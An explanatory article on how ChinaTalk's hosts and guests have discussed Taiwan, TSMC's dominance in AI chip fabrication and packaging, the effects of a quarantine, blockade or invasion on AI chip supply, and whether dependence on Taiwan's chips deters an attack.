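# ChinaTalk on Taiwan, TSMC and the risk of war to the AI chip supply

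## ChinaTalk, TSMC and why AI chips depend on Taiwan

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy, which the American analyst Jordan Schneider founded and still edits. It often covers Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and in particular TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including almost all of the processors that train and run the strongest AI models. A war over Taiwan, or even a partial closure of its ports, could cut off AI chips for most of the world. Since at least 2022, Schneider, his colleagues and his guests have argued about how bad that would be, and about whether the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips makes an attack less likely.

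### The outlet and its formats

Schneider came to China fairly late. He told The Browser's *Browser Interviews* that he never took a Chinese class as an undergraduate, worked for some years as a policy and macroeconomic analyst, and moved to Beijing in 2017 for a master's degree at Peking University. Pod Engine's *ChinaTalk*, a directory entry, dates the first episode to 21 September 2017 and lists 588 episodes by early November 2026. The show was called ChinaEconTalk in its early years and already covered AI. Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the ChinaEconTalk Podcast* presented it to Sinica's listeners with Schneider's conversation with the researcher Jeff Ding about China's AI plans. Schneider also translated Chinese press articles on technology, business and political economy for the newsletter in those years.

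ChinaTalk stayed small for a long time. According to its *Our Year in Review*, 2025 was only Schneider's third year of working on it full time, and the year he decided to build a research team. By mid-2026 the newsletter had 75,000 subscribers, and two of its analysts had published their own estimate that China has about one-eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk now calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". It lists among its past funders the AI company Anthropic, which needs a great many AI chips. Schneider writes that he accepts only unrestricted money, so that funders do not choose the topics.

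ChinaTalk covers Taiwan in several formats, the oldest of which is the long interview. One interview important to the deterrence debate is with Jared McKinney of the Air War College, a US Air Force school, and Peter Harris of Colorado State University, about their monograph on how to avoid war in the Taiwan Strait. ChinaTalk discusses the chip industry mostly on a looser show, Transistor Radio. Its episodes appear on the *ChinaTalk* page of Lawfare, a US site on national security law that carries the podcast without editing it.

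Second Breakfast, a separate weekly show on military questions, began in 2025. Its regulars include the veterans Tony Stark, Justin McIntosh and Eric Robinson. The notes to the launch episode in Schneider's *ChinaTalk* feed list "AGI nihilism in the Taiwan fight" among the topics (AGI is artificial general intelligence). According to the podcast directory Play Podcasts, the show was renamed WarTalk on 10 April 2026, after six weeks of war between the United States and Iran. An episode two weeks later had "No Ammo for Taiwan" in its title.

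ChinaTalk also publishes reporting from Taiwan. Lily Ottinger, the managing editor, lived there for three and a half years and left in March 2026. In *Goodbye, Taiwan*, Ottinger (2026) wrote about breakfast cereal, pet meerkats and her husband's grandparents, and complained that conversations with friends at home always end up on invasion timelines. ChinaTalk's Taiwan archive also has pieces by Jordyn Haime, including one on Chinese tourists in Kinmen, a group of Taiwan-governed islands a few kilometres off the Chinese coast.

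Much of this material is transcribed conversation, which doesn't have the standing of a study. In the first episode of ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* under that name, McIntosh quoted Napoleon as boasting that he spent 30,000 lives a month. Schneider looked the line up later in the recording and found that it was apocryphal. Other errors surely go uncaught, so a figure that a guest gives from memory needs checking against outside data before anyone relies on it. ChinaTalk also has no house position. Guests contradict the hosts and one another, so each claim represents only the view of the person who made it.

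### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most AI chips, owns no fabs (factories that make chips). In a conversation published as *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Lennart Heim, who studies AI hardware, explained how the work is divided. Training an AI model consists largely of matrix multiplications (evidently misprinted in the transcript as "metrics and applications"), which thousands of small circuits can carry out at the same time. Specialised processors therefore do the job ten to a hundred times more efficiently than general-purpose ones. Nvidia finds better arrangements of circuits, while manufacturers such as TSMC make the transistors smaller, and the two gains multiply.

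Nvidia sends the finished layout to TSMC as a data file. TSMC turns it into a set of masks and uses them to print the pattern, layer by layer, on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Between exposures, other tools, many of them American or Japanese, add material, etch it away and clean the surface. After roughly three months, the wafer holds several dozen large processors. Some of them will not work, and the share that do is called the yield.

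Engineers name each generation of this process in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, though it has long since stopped measuring any particular part of the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, Nvidia's Blackwell processors, AMD's server chips and Apple's laptop chips are built on the 5 nm and 3 nm generations, which together brought in 60 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025.

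A processor alone is of little use for AI because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed millimetres from the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The stacks are shipped to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then attaches the assembly to a base. This process is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC controls essentially all of the world's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components*. It also controls the vast majority of manufacturing capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm.

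The packaged chips next go to server makers, the largest of which are also Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. TVBS News attributes Taiwan's advantage to having the whole sequence within a small area. That slightly overstates the concentration, since the server makers also run assembly plants in several other countries and could shift work among them. The finished racks then go to data centres, mostly in the United States.

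The design is American, the critical machine is Dutch and the memory is mostly Korean. Fabrication and packaging happen in Taiwan, though TSMC now also makes some wafers in Arizona. The chip can't be finished without both steps, however much Korean memory is in stock.

There is also very little spare capacity. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, put TSMC's monthly capacity targets at 165,000 wafers for 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS, with the 3 nm lines fully booked. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that customers wanted more than the company could supply, and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The industry has no idle leading-edge factories elsewhere that could make up part of a loss in Taiwan.

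### Why the published shares differ

Published figures on Taiwan and chips range from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, often described in the same words. Most are defensible, but they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from counting every kind of chip, including memory and the cheap, older sorts that go into cars and washing machines. On that basis Taiwan has about 21 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity, according to a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission that Liu cites in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. Taiwan's share of foundry capacity, meaning factories that make chips to other companies' designs, was about 46 percent in 2023, according to the Taipei research firm TrendForce. The firm forecast that this share would fall to 41 percent by 2027, according to Semiconductor Digest.

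Taiwan's share rises again when only newer processes are counted, though the figure depends heavily on the cutoff. TrendForce uses 16/14 nm, a generation that first reached the market more than ten years ago, and put Taiwan's share of capacity at 68 percent in 2023. For processes that use EUV machines, the share was close to 80 percent. The trade commission uses a 10 nm cutoff and arrives at about 92 percent. This is the most quoted figure, but it usually appears without its date, and it predates most of the recent construction outside Taiwan. Van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, reports that TrendForce expected Taiwan's share under the 16/14 nm cutoff to fall from 68 to 60 percent in 2027, while the American share grew from 12 to 17 percent.

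Writers often confuse TSMC's market share with Taiwan's. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC specialises in the newest processes, and a 3 nm wafer sells for several times the price of an old-process wafer, so its share of revenue is far larger than its share of wafers. The 72.5 percent includes TSMC's revenue from fabs abroad but not the revenue of Taiwan's other foundries. IDC expects TSMC's share for 2026 to be 44 percent because it uses a wider definition of the market, "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging firms and companies such as Intel that make their own designs.

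For the risk that war poses to AI, TSMC's share of AI chips matters more than its share of all chips. A 2026 report on the state of AI found that TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The main exception is Huawei, which relies on Chinese fabs and supplies a small part of the world's total. "Nearly all" includes chips TSMC makes outside Taiwan, and no comparably recent figure separates them out. The share made in Taiwan is probably not much lower yet, because most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs and almost all of its advanced packaging are there.

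Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan therefore has no monopoly on the technology. But those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and neither company comes near TSMC in the volume it can offer to outside customers. AI developers would lose that volume if a war cut off supply from Taiwan.

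### The dispute over Taiwan

The People's Republic of China regards Taiwan as part of its territory but has never governed it. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification, but a 2005 law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of a peaceful settlement run out. Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the losing side of the Chinese civil war retreated there, and its voters have elected their president for the past three decades. Few states formally recognise it. The United States has recognised Beijing since 1979. US law provides for arms sales to Taiwan and requires Washington to keep the capacity to resist an attack on it, but no treaty or statute obliges American forces to fight. Successive presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from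 declaring independence.

How ambiguous US policy is depends on the president. Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and aides then said that policy had not changed. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, discussed on ChinaTalk why Trump leans further into ambiguity than Biden did, according to the episode description on Play Podcasts. In January 2026, Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst of China, told Schneider that Trump does not seem personally invested in Taiwan, that the new US defence strategy does not mention the island, and that Beijing has noticed.

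### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could use that opening in ways that range from imposing paperwork to landing troops. People use the terms for these options loosely, but the differences between the options matter a great deal for the chip supply.

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard and customs officers take control of traffic to and from Taiwan and present this as law enforcement. They might order every ship bound for a Taiwanese port to declare its cargo to Chinese customs first, and board the ones that refuse. Many ships would still get through, but late and with higher insurance premiums, and Beijing could tighten or relax the rules from week to week. The fabs are not attacked and can keep working as long as fuel, chemicals, gases and spare parts arrive. Finished chips are light and valuable and mostly leave by air, so a quarantine of the sea lanes alone would disrupt the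 fabs' inputs more than their exports.

A blockade uses military force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan, and international law treats it as an act of war. Even if the fabs are undamaged, chips cannot get out and memory cannot get in for packaging. Taiwan also has to ration electricity, because it imports nearly all of its fuel.

In an invasion, Chinese troops land to seize the island. Commercial shipping stops because the strait is a battlefield. Unlike in the milder scenarios, the fabs themselves are also in danger, whether from missiles, power cuts, sabotage or the engineers who run them fleeing. Production could in principle resume when ships returned after a quarantine or a short blockade, but an invasion might leave no working fabs.

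China has practised for the last two of these. ChinaTalk's introduction to the McKinney and Harris interview mentions a Chinese exercise that rehearsed encircling Taiwan, and invasion drills in Inner Mongolia at a replica of the presidential palace. Beijing could also move from one option to another. If American warships escorted freighters through a quarantine, China would have to let them pass or use force, and using force would turn the quarantine into a blockade.

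## Could TSMC be captured or replaced?

ChinaTalk's guests mostly doubt that China could run TSMC's fabs after seizing them in an invasion. Their estimates of how long the rest of the world would need to rebuild what it had lost range from a few months to a decade or more.

### What an occupier would get

Schneider took up both questions in a 2022 post called "War in Taiwan and AI Timelines". The body of the post is a transcript from Schneider's podcast episode *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* The guests were Eric Breckenfeld, who directed technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, and Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Despite the post's title, Schneider gave no estimate of how a war would change the pace of AI, and admitted to being new to that literature.

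Breckenfeld said that Ukraine's farmland and gas would be worth having even if everyone had left, whereas Taiwan's value to the chip industry lies in its workforce. Rivals can buy the same machines as TSMC, but they lack its experience of making the thousands of small adjustments needed to get a high yield from a process that everyone else finds difficult. That experience is partly in TSMC's guarded records and partly in its engineers' heads, so an occupier would need those engineers to work willingly and well.

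To run captured fabs, China would also need TSMC's suppliers. ASML and American toolmakers such as Applied Materials keep teams next to the fabs, and Breckenfeld did not believe ASML would keep sending people to a fab under Chinese occupation. Khan thought China might keep some Taiwanese engineers, since many would find it hard to leave. Khan expected foreign staff to go home and take their expertise to fabs elsewhere, though only after a delay. Breckenfeld concluded that China could destroy Taiwan's chip industry but could not take it over.

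This argument is convincing for leading-edge chips, because the fabs would run normally again only if every part of it were wrong. But the guests did not discuss the smaller gains China might make by capturing TSMC. China already runs older processes in its own fabs and might keep some of Taiwan's older fabs running. The leading-edge fabs also contain EUV machines, which China cannot buy because of export controls, the US-led rules that limit its access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese engineers could learn something from taking these machines apart, even if they never ran again.

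### The estimates of 2022

In their introduction to the post, Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad claimed that replacing Taiwan's chip industry would cost trillions of dollars, and that global output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. They gave no source or calculation for either figure. The interview partly supports the claim of a long delay, but not those numbers. Breckenfeld thought that new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take a few years at best, with no guarantee of good yields, and that without Taiwan's engineers the builders would be "a decade behind, at least". This judgement is informed, but Breckenfeld's employer had lobbied for subsidies to build fabs in America.

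The predicted collapse in output is harder to defend. Taiwan has about a fifth of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds, and losing that would not by itself set production back two decades. Schneider argued in a reply to a reader that Samsung and Intel could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace. If so, a war would also stop fabs in South Korea and the United States. But Schneider did not name the inputs or say how long existing stocks would last, and a plant that makes chemicals or parts is usually quicker to build than a leading-edge fab. Some fall in output outside Taiwan is plausible, but the claim that it would last fifteen years needs much better evidence.

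### Three answers on Second Breakfast

In an August 2025 episode transcribed in ChinaTalk's *Launching our Defense Podcast!*, Eric Robinson complained that people talk about Taiwan as if it were Arrakis, the planet in *Dune* that is the only source of a substance everyone needs. Robinson thought the comparison was wrong because TSMC's processes are "exportable, downloadable, and replicated".

Justin McIntosh recalled that when he visited Intel during Pat Gelsinger's tenure as CEO, executives said they could replace a substantial part of TSMC's production within months. McIntosh did not vouch for the claim, and added sarcastically that Intel had never over-promised anything. He complained that a leading American company had been telling people Taiwan was dispensable.

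Tony Stark called the idea of duplicating TSMC quickly and cheaply insane. If TSMC "went under tomorrow", Stark said, replicating it would take ten years and probably half a trillion dollars, because the supply chains would have to move as well as the fabs. But Stark added that nobody would need to replicate all of it at once, which matters a good deal for AI.

None of the three veterans is a chip engineer. Stark had worked in Congress, and Robinson is also a lawyer, according to Schneider in *Second Breakfast*. They were arguing from general knowledge, and none of them showed how they arrived at a number. TSMC's record abroad is a better guide.

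### What Arizona has shown

TSMC decided in 2020 to build a fab in Phoenix. Its founder, Morris Chang, who had retired by then, called American fabs "an exercise in futility", according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. TSMC's earlier American venture, WaferTech, had given the company reason for doubt.

ChinaTalk covered TSMC's early troubles in Arizona. In *TSMC Takes Arizona* (2024), the journalist Viola Zhou described rigid hierarchies, Taiwanese engineers struggling with the move, and friction with new American employees. In *How did Arizona lock in billion-dollar investments*, Ian O'Grady, an adviser to Arizona's governor, later told Schneider about labour disputes and building permits. Phoenix also tried to make the Taiwanese feel at home, with Mandarin programmes in schools and a branch of the dumpling chain Din Tai Fung, according to *Arizona's Abundance Playbook*.

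The first fab nevertheless works. TSMC told investors in January 2026, in remarks that SemiWiki reposted, that the fab had entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. It uses N4, a 4 nm process from the same family as the 5 nm one. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The city is not a neutral source on its biggest investor, but Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab is also contributing to TSMC's profits, which would be difficult with poor yields. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That count combines chips for phones, tablets and watches, so it gives little idea of how many AI processors the fab could make.

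So Robinson was right that the processes can travel. But TSMC itself set them up in Arizona, with its own engineers and its suppliers' full cooperation, and still needed about four years. After a war in Taiwan, the people who trained the Phoenix staff might be dead, trapped or scattered. McIntosh sensibly suggested offering American citizenship to TSMC employees above a certain rank so that they could get out quickly.

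The later plants are at very different stages:

| Arizona plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, tools due in the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Under construction, tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
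| Fourth fab | No process given | Early site work | No date |
| Fifth fab | No process given | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Planned before 2029 |

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in spring 2025, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). If the fab meets its target, it will have taken up to five years, in peacetime, with customers waiting and government help. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Wei has an interest in telling investors that nobody can catch up quickly, but the construction dates in Phoenix also suggest that catching up would be slow.

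Time is a bigger obstacle to TSMC's expansion in Arizona than money. The company plans to spend $265 billion there, and the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre for that sum. Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but he had counted $100 billion twice and TSMC corrected him, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Wei gave no firm schedule for the latest additions.

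These plans allow a rough check on Stark's estimate of half a trillion dollars. According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer once the announced fabs are complete. If $265 billion buys 30 percent, the whole would cost nearly $900 billion. This calculation is crude because the budget also covers older processes and packaging, and the 30 percent may not include the newest fabs. Still, Stark's figure looks, if anything, a little low for a complete replacement at American prices. The 2022 estimate of "trillions" looks high for TSMC alone, but it covered Taiwan's whole chip industry.

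### Taiwan keeps the newest processes

Arizona's 4 nm fab is two generations behind Taiwan, where TSMC is already increasing production at 2 nm. By the time TSMC makes 3 nm chips in volume in Arizona, it expects to have begun trial production of A14, the generation after 2 nm. It expects volume production of A14 in 2028. TSMC also lists A14 for Arizona, but gives no date.

Part of this gap is government policy. Electronics360 reported in May 2025 that Taiwan was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad. Taiwanese officials have described the aim as keeping overseas fabs at least one generation behind those at home. TSMC could still make good AI chips in Arizona under the rule, since slightly older processes are good enough for AI developers, but the rule does keep the development of new processes in Taiwan. If Taiwan's research teams were lost,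 the Arizona fabs could keep making chips with their existing processes, but the next generation would be delayed.

TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. In the July call, Wei said the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there over the next several years. Arizona's share can therefore grow while the amount of production at risk in Taiwan also grows.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel and Samsung can both make 2 nm chips, so nobody would have to reinvent the technology if TSMC were lost, but moving a product to another foundry is hard. Each company's process has its own design rules, so the customer has to redesign the chip, try it out on test wafers, fix what fails and wait for the factory to reach a decent yield. Wei told analysts in July that the whole process takes about five years. An analyst on the same call said that several US companies were talking to TSMC's competitors,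 so some of this work may already be under way.

In an emergency, customers would surely move faster than that. Governments could also push Intel to give up capacity it now uses for its own laptop and server processors. But nothing in the public record of 2026 suggests TSMC could be replaced within months. Since Intel's executives made that promise to McIntosh, TSMC's share of foundry revenue has reached a record, even though customers short of chips had good reason to buy elsewhere.

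Intel's best prospect as a substitute may be in packaging, where it has a method called EMIB-T for joining processors and memory. Analysts asked Wei twice whether this threatened TSMC. Wei welcomed it, saying TSMC is so short of packaging capacity that the shortage now limits its customers' growth. Executives rarely concede that much to a competitor, which makes the statement more credible than the remarks about milk. Intel would still have to match an established process. TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines have yields above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Low yields at this stage are expensive because each failure can waste a finished processor and the memory beside it.

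### The part that AI needs

Most of what TSMC makes is not for AI. It also makes chips for phones, cars, laptops and industrial equipment. After a disaster, governments could decide to prioritize AI processors or military chips, which is the different problem that Stark mentioned.

TSMC's packaging capacity allows a rough estimate of how much Arizona could replace. IDC estimates that TSMC is targeting CoWoS capacity of 125,000 wafers a month. Memory takes up much of each package, so even allowing for rejects, those lines probably use at most about 125,000 wafers of processors a month. In 2022 TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year in total, or about 50,000 a month. If they ran at full output and set aside orders from Apple and every other customer, they might supply roughly 40 percent of the processors that TSMC can package today. The real share would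 be lower, because this estimate leaves out the chips that link processors together and assumes that the fabs can run without supplies from Taiwan. It would still be far more than the public debate about ten-year replacement times suggests.

Phoenix cannot finish those chips, though. A TSMC executive said in April 2026 that the company aims to have CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Taibao, in southern Taiwan. A war in 2027 would leave Arizona with usable processors but very few places to package them. If TSMC keeps to its dates, a reduced but working supply of AI chips would remain outside Taiwan in a 2030 war. TSMC's fab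 in Kumamoto, Japan, should start producing 3 nm wafers in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), and could add to that supply if the fighting had not spread there.

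## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

A war that wrecked TSMC would hurt every country that buys advanced chips, including China. The idea that this protects Taiwan became known as the silicon shield after the journalist Craig Addison published a book with that title in 2001. At the time, Taiwan mattered mainly for personal computers and their parts. ChinaTalk discussed the term's history in an interview with Lin Hongwen, who has reported on Taiwan's chip industry for more than thirty years.

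### Whose dependence is supposed to prevent a war?

People use the name for two different arguments. One is that Beijing holds back because in a war it would lose chips that China cannot make or buy elsewhere. This works only if China depends on Taiwan's chips, its leaders expect an attack to stop the supply, and they care more about that loss than about a political goal that the Communist Party has held since 1949.

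The other argument is that Washington would fight for Taiwan because the US economy runs on its chips, and that Beijing, knowing this, leaves the island alone. This works only if American leaders believe that fighting would save the supply, which is doubtful in an invasion because the fabs are unlikely to survive a battle around them. American dependence is therefore a much better reason to prevent an invasion than to join a war that has already begun. The argument is stronger for a quarantine or blockade, when the fabs are still intact and American escorts might reopen trade.

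In its strongest form, the case for the shield requires only that Beijing think the United States might fight. American companies now have more money than ever depending on Taiwan's factories. An attack would hurt other countries too, which gives them a reason to help.

Some people in Washington seem to have taken this case seriously. Dean Ball, who had just left a White House job in AI policy, discussed Taiwan on another podcast in August 2025. According to Schneider on ChinaTalk, Ball said the US government was "explicitly executing a Silicon Shield strategy", making Taiwan's chip industry so indispensable that other countries would have to care about the island's security. Schneider prefaced the quote with "something to the effect of", so it's weak evidence of official policy.

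A trade agreement in January 2026 tied the American and Taiwanese economies more closely. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit for them. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that joint work on AI chips could reinforce the shield. But much of that money will pay for factories in the United States, which might weaken the shield by making the country less dependent on Taiwan's chips.

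### Schneider's objections

Schneider granted Ball that Japan and the Philippines might do more to help defend Taiwan if they understood that a war would cut global GDP by a double-digit percentage. But Schneider objected to making economic cost the basis of deterrence. In Schneider's view, the best deterrent is a strong military and an enemy who is certain that you would use it, and economic entanglement belongs in the fourth or fifth tier.

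Schneider said that economic deterrence had failed throughout history, citing the trade of Megara and Corinth before the Peloponnesian War. Tony Stark agreed, and compared the silicon shield to the scene in *Blazing Saddles* in which the sheriff takes himself hostage and threatens to shoot.

The history is less one-sided than that. A list of wars between trading partners leaves out the wars that trade prevented, which nobody can identify. Megara is also an awkward example for Schneider, because Athens had shut Megarian merchants out of its markets shortly before the war, and Sparta demanded that Athens let them back in. The case could equally be a warning against cutting off a rival's trade. Still, history does show that trade can't guarantee peace, which is enough to make trade a poor foundation for a strategy.

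Stark offered evidence from working in Congress, where staff had tried to make Wall Street understand how much it would lose in a war over Taiwan. They hoped that investors would press for stronger deterrence. The investors understood, but they responded by moving their own money somewhere safer. People who learn that they depend on Taiwan may try to depend on it less.

Schneider noticed the US government doing much the same thing. It wanted the world's need for TSMC to prevent a war, but it was also pushing TSMC to build in America and trying to rescue Intel. Schneider said anyone serious about maximising the shield would let Intel fail, and found it reassuring that Washington was not doing so. A government that thinks deterrence might fail is right to support chip production outside Taiwan, even if that weakens the shield a little.

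Schneider also asked whether Americans would break a blockade for chip exports. "If China's smart, they just let the chips out," he said, and then Americans might not care. Eric Robinson said more bluntly that the world was not going to war for Taiwan.

This is Schneider's best objection because it applies to the milder forms of attack, where American dependence otherwise gives Washington its strongest reason to act. Beijing could stop oil tankers but let through cargo planes carrying processors. American companies would then have a reason to oppose intervention, since fighting would endanger those deliveries. But the plan could fail in ways Schneider didn't mention. Taiwan's government could withhold chip exports until the ships got through, or a fuel shortage could shut the fabs even if Beijing wanted them to keep running.

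### Constraints and restraints

A year earlier, in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* (2024), McKinney and Harris had given Schneider a more careful way to think about this by distinguishing constraints from restraints. A constraint is something outside a state that makes an attack hard or impossible, while a restraint is its leaders' own reason not to attack even though they could. McKinney gave the example of a driver whose car can supposedly do 120 miles an hour but who goes slower for fear of killing someone or ending up in jail.

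According to McKinney, constraints kept Taiwan safe from the mid-1950s until about 2004. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan for part of that time, and stationed troops and tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Taiwan's air force was also better than China's. In 1958 it became the first to shoot down aircraft with guided missiles, and destroyed about thirty Chinese planes while losing four of its own.

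China has since acquired modern fighters, and missiles that can hit aircraft carriers. Taiwan let its defence spending fall from more than 5 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s to less than 2 percent, and raised it again only recently. Nicholas Welch, who co-hosted the interview, said that Taiwan's safety now depended almost entirely on restraints such as Taiwan's chip industry and China's hopes for trade.

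Chips are therefore a less dependable deterrent than a fleet, which takes years to build or lose, because a leader can quickly decide that an attack is worth losing the chips. Outsiders might not notice that change of mind. McKinney stressed that nobody knows what Xi Jinping thinks, and Harris said that you can never really tell what is deterring an adversary.

Harris concluded from this uncertainty that Taiwan should have as many layers of deterrence as possible. That partly answers Schneider, since a fourth-tier deterrent is still worth having when nobody knows which tier is preventing an attack. But Harris also called it a mistake for Taiwan to have relied on Chinese self-restraint while neglecting its army, and Schneider agrees.

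Harris argued that Chinese leaders will hold back only while they find the status quo barely tolerable, and that if they come to believe they are losing Taiwan for good, they will weigh that against the loss of chips. McKinney saw signs of impatience. Deng Xiaoping had said that unification might take a thousand years, but McKinney read a 2021 party resolution as setting a deadline of 2049.

Schneider sounded more hopeful about economic deterrence in that conversation than in 2025, saying that the biggest downside for Beijing was still trillions of dollars in economic losses, regardless of who had the better fighter jets. The two positions are compatible if Schneider meant the total economic cost of a war, including lost trade and sanctions, and not just the loss of chips. A Chinese leader could fear that total cost and still care very little about TSMC.

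### Threatening to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris proposed a much harsher form of chip deterrence in "Broken Nest", a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly. They recommended a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" in which the United States and Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that the island would be a burden to whoever conquered it. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, later also argued for destroying the factories, and compared this to Britain sinking the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany.

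The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects the idea. It argues that Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, so neither the hope of gaining the fabs nor the fear of losing them would decide whether it attacks. Like Breckenfeld, it points out that captured fabs would fail without American machines and support. The threat also frightens people it isn't meant to deter. In February 2023 Chinese state media began reporting an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister used the phrase the next month.

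The propaganda shows that the proposal did harm. The claim about Beijing's motives is plausible but harder to prove. If it is true, it undermines the shield itself as well as "Broken Nest", because leaders who have accepted the economic cost of a war have also accepted the loss of Taiwan's chips. The shield would not deter them even without any threat to blow up the fabs.

The threat to destroy TSMC's fabs has probably also become less believable since 2021. Export controls have cut China off from many of TSMC's best products, while American AI companies have come to need far more of them. Destroying the fabs would now hurt the American AI industry more than the Chinese one. A president might still order it to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands, but would gain little if captured fabs would soon stop running anyway.

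*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers helps deter a Chinese invasion. Pham and Scholten argue that a self-sufficient TSMC would tempt China to invade, because China could seize the factories and run them. But the factories need ASML's EUV machines, which in turn need German light sources and optics. TSMC also relies on mostly American design software and on Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

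This explains well why conquering Taiwan would not bring China the kind of gain Japan hoped for when it seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. But it removes only one reason to invade, and a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons won't be deterred by the prospect of the fabs stopping. Suppliers could deter it only by threatening to withhold something China still gets from them, and China already can't buy EUV machines. Pham and Scholten themselves warn that export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and that it would then have less to lose from a war.

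### Do export controls make Taiwan less safe?

In 2022, just after the Biden administration introduced broad controls on chip sales to China, Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group described a debate in ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers* over whether the United States should keep China dependent on it for older technology. Very strict controls would end that dependence, because American firms could no longer sell to the affected Chinese companies. Goujon also warned that escalation over technology and escalation over Taiwan could each worsen the other, especially if China felt pushed towards an existential crisis.

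Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, makes the best-known version of the argument. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in February 2025, he argued that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC. American restrictions have weakened that reason since 2018. The restrictions barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020, and Chinese companies learned to get by with chips from SMIC, China's largest foundry. Meanwhile, the American AI industry came to depend on Taiwan completely. A war that destroyed TSMC would therefore hurt China less than before and the United States more.

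Thompson wanted to make China depend on Taiwan's chips again. Under the plan, Washington would let Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. It would also close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking tools so that SMIC fell further behind. The United States would use the time gained to build up its own factories. Thompson admitted that the plan would "unleash" China in AI, and called some of its ideas downright dangerous.

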